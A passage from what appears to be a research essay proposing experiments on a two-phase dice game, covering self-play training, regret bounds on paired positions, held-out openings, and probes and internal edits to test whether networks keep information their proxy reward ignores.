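The networks should choose each move from the current position, with no memory of earlier moves. Otherwise, a network given only the tops could retain some of the fronts it had chosen. Choosing moves this way also rules out the fixed-plan mistake, so any remaining errors must come from the inputs, the representation or how the network uses them.

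Each network should train against copies of itself. Fronts don't directly affect the first-phase score, but an opponent playing for the final result would consider them when choosing a gift. Training on the first-phase reward could then lead a network to encode the fronts, because they would help it predict which die it was about to receive. Researchers should also set the fronts at random in many training games, because a network whose reward doesn't depend on the front might always choose the same one.

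#### Measuring regret

For the main test, researchers would use the solver to find pairs of positions that have identical tops but different fronts and share no best gift. The two dice showing 4 would form such a pair in a close game. The sequential version is simpler to score because A always has a best gift that doesn't require choosing at random.

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the wrong gift lowers the score by at least 1. A network that responds identically to both positions therefore has an average regret of at least 0.5 over the pair. This is the merging condition from the earlier discussion of state abstractions, with a numerical lower bound on the regret. The networks that see only the tops can't get below 0.5, whatever reward they are trained on. If a network that sees the fronts gets below 0.5, it must distinguish the two positions.

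The game is also small enough to test whether the networks generalize. Six dice can show 462 different sets of numbers, and each of the two reference dice has 20 possible positions, which gives 184,800 openings. Researchers could, for example, exclude every opening in which A's reference die shows 4 from training, then test the networks on those openings.

#### Reading and changing the internal state

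A probe could be trained to predict whether a die will score in the second phase. The top faces alone partly predict this, because a die with 1 or 6 on top can't have 6 in front. Researchers should therefore test the probe on positions with the same top faces, and run it on untrained networks for comparison.

Researchers could test whether a network uses the fronts by taking the position with two dice showing 4 and editing the internal state so that the probe reads their fronts as swapped. If the network uses the fronts, it should then give away the other die. The reverse edit, starting from the swapped position, should make it give away the original die. As in the test suggested earlier for language models, random edits of the same size should produce neither change.

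The most informative network to test is the one that receives the fronts as input but trains only on first-phase scores. Researchers could freeze it and train a new last layer on final results. If its regret on the paired positions fell well below 0.5, and below that of an untrained network with a last layer trained the same way, then first-phase training had left useful information about the fronts in the representation. The original network's poor gifts would then come from how its last layer used that information.

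If the new layer did not help, the fronts might be missing, or the network might store them in a form that a single layer can't use, as in the XOR example. Researchers should therefore also try replacing the new last layer with a small network that has a hidden layer. If that failed too, and probes of the same kind could not distinguish positions with the same tops, that would be good evidence that the network had dropped what its proxy did not reward.
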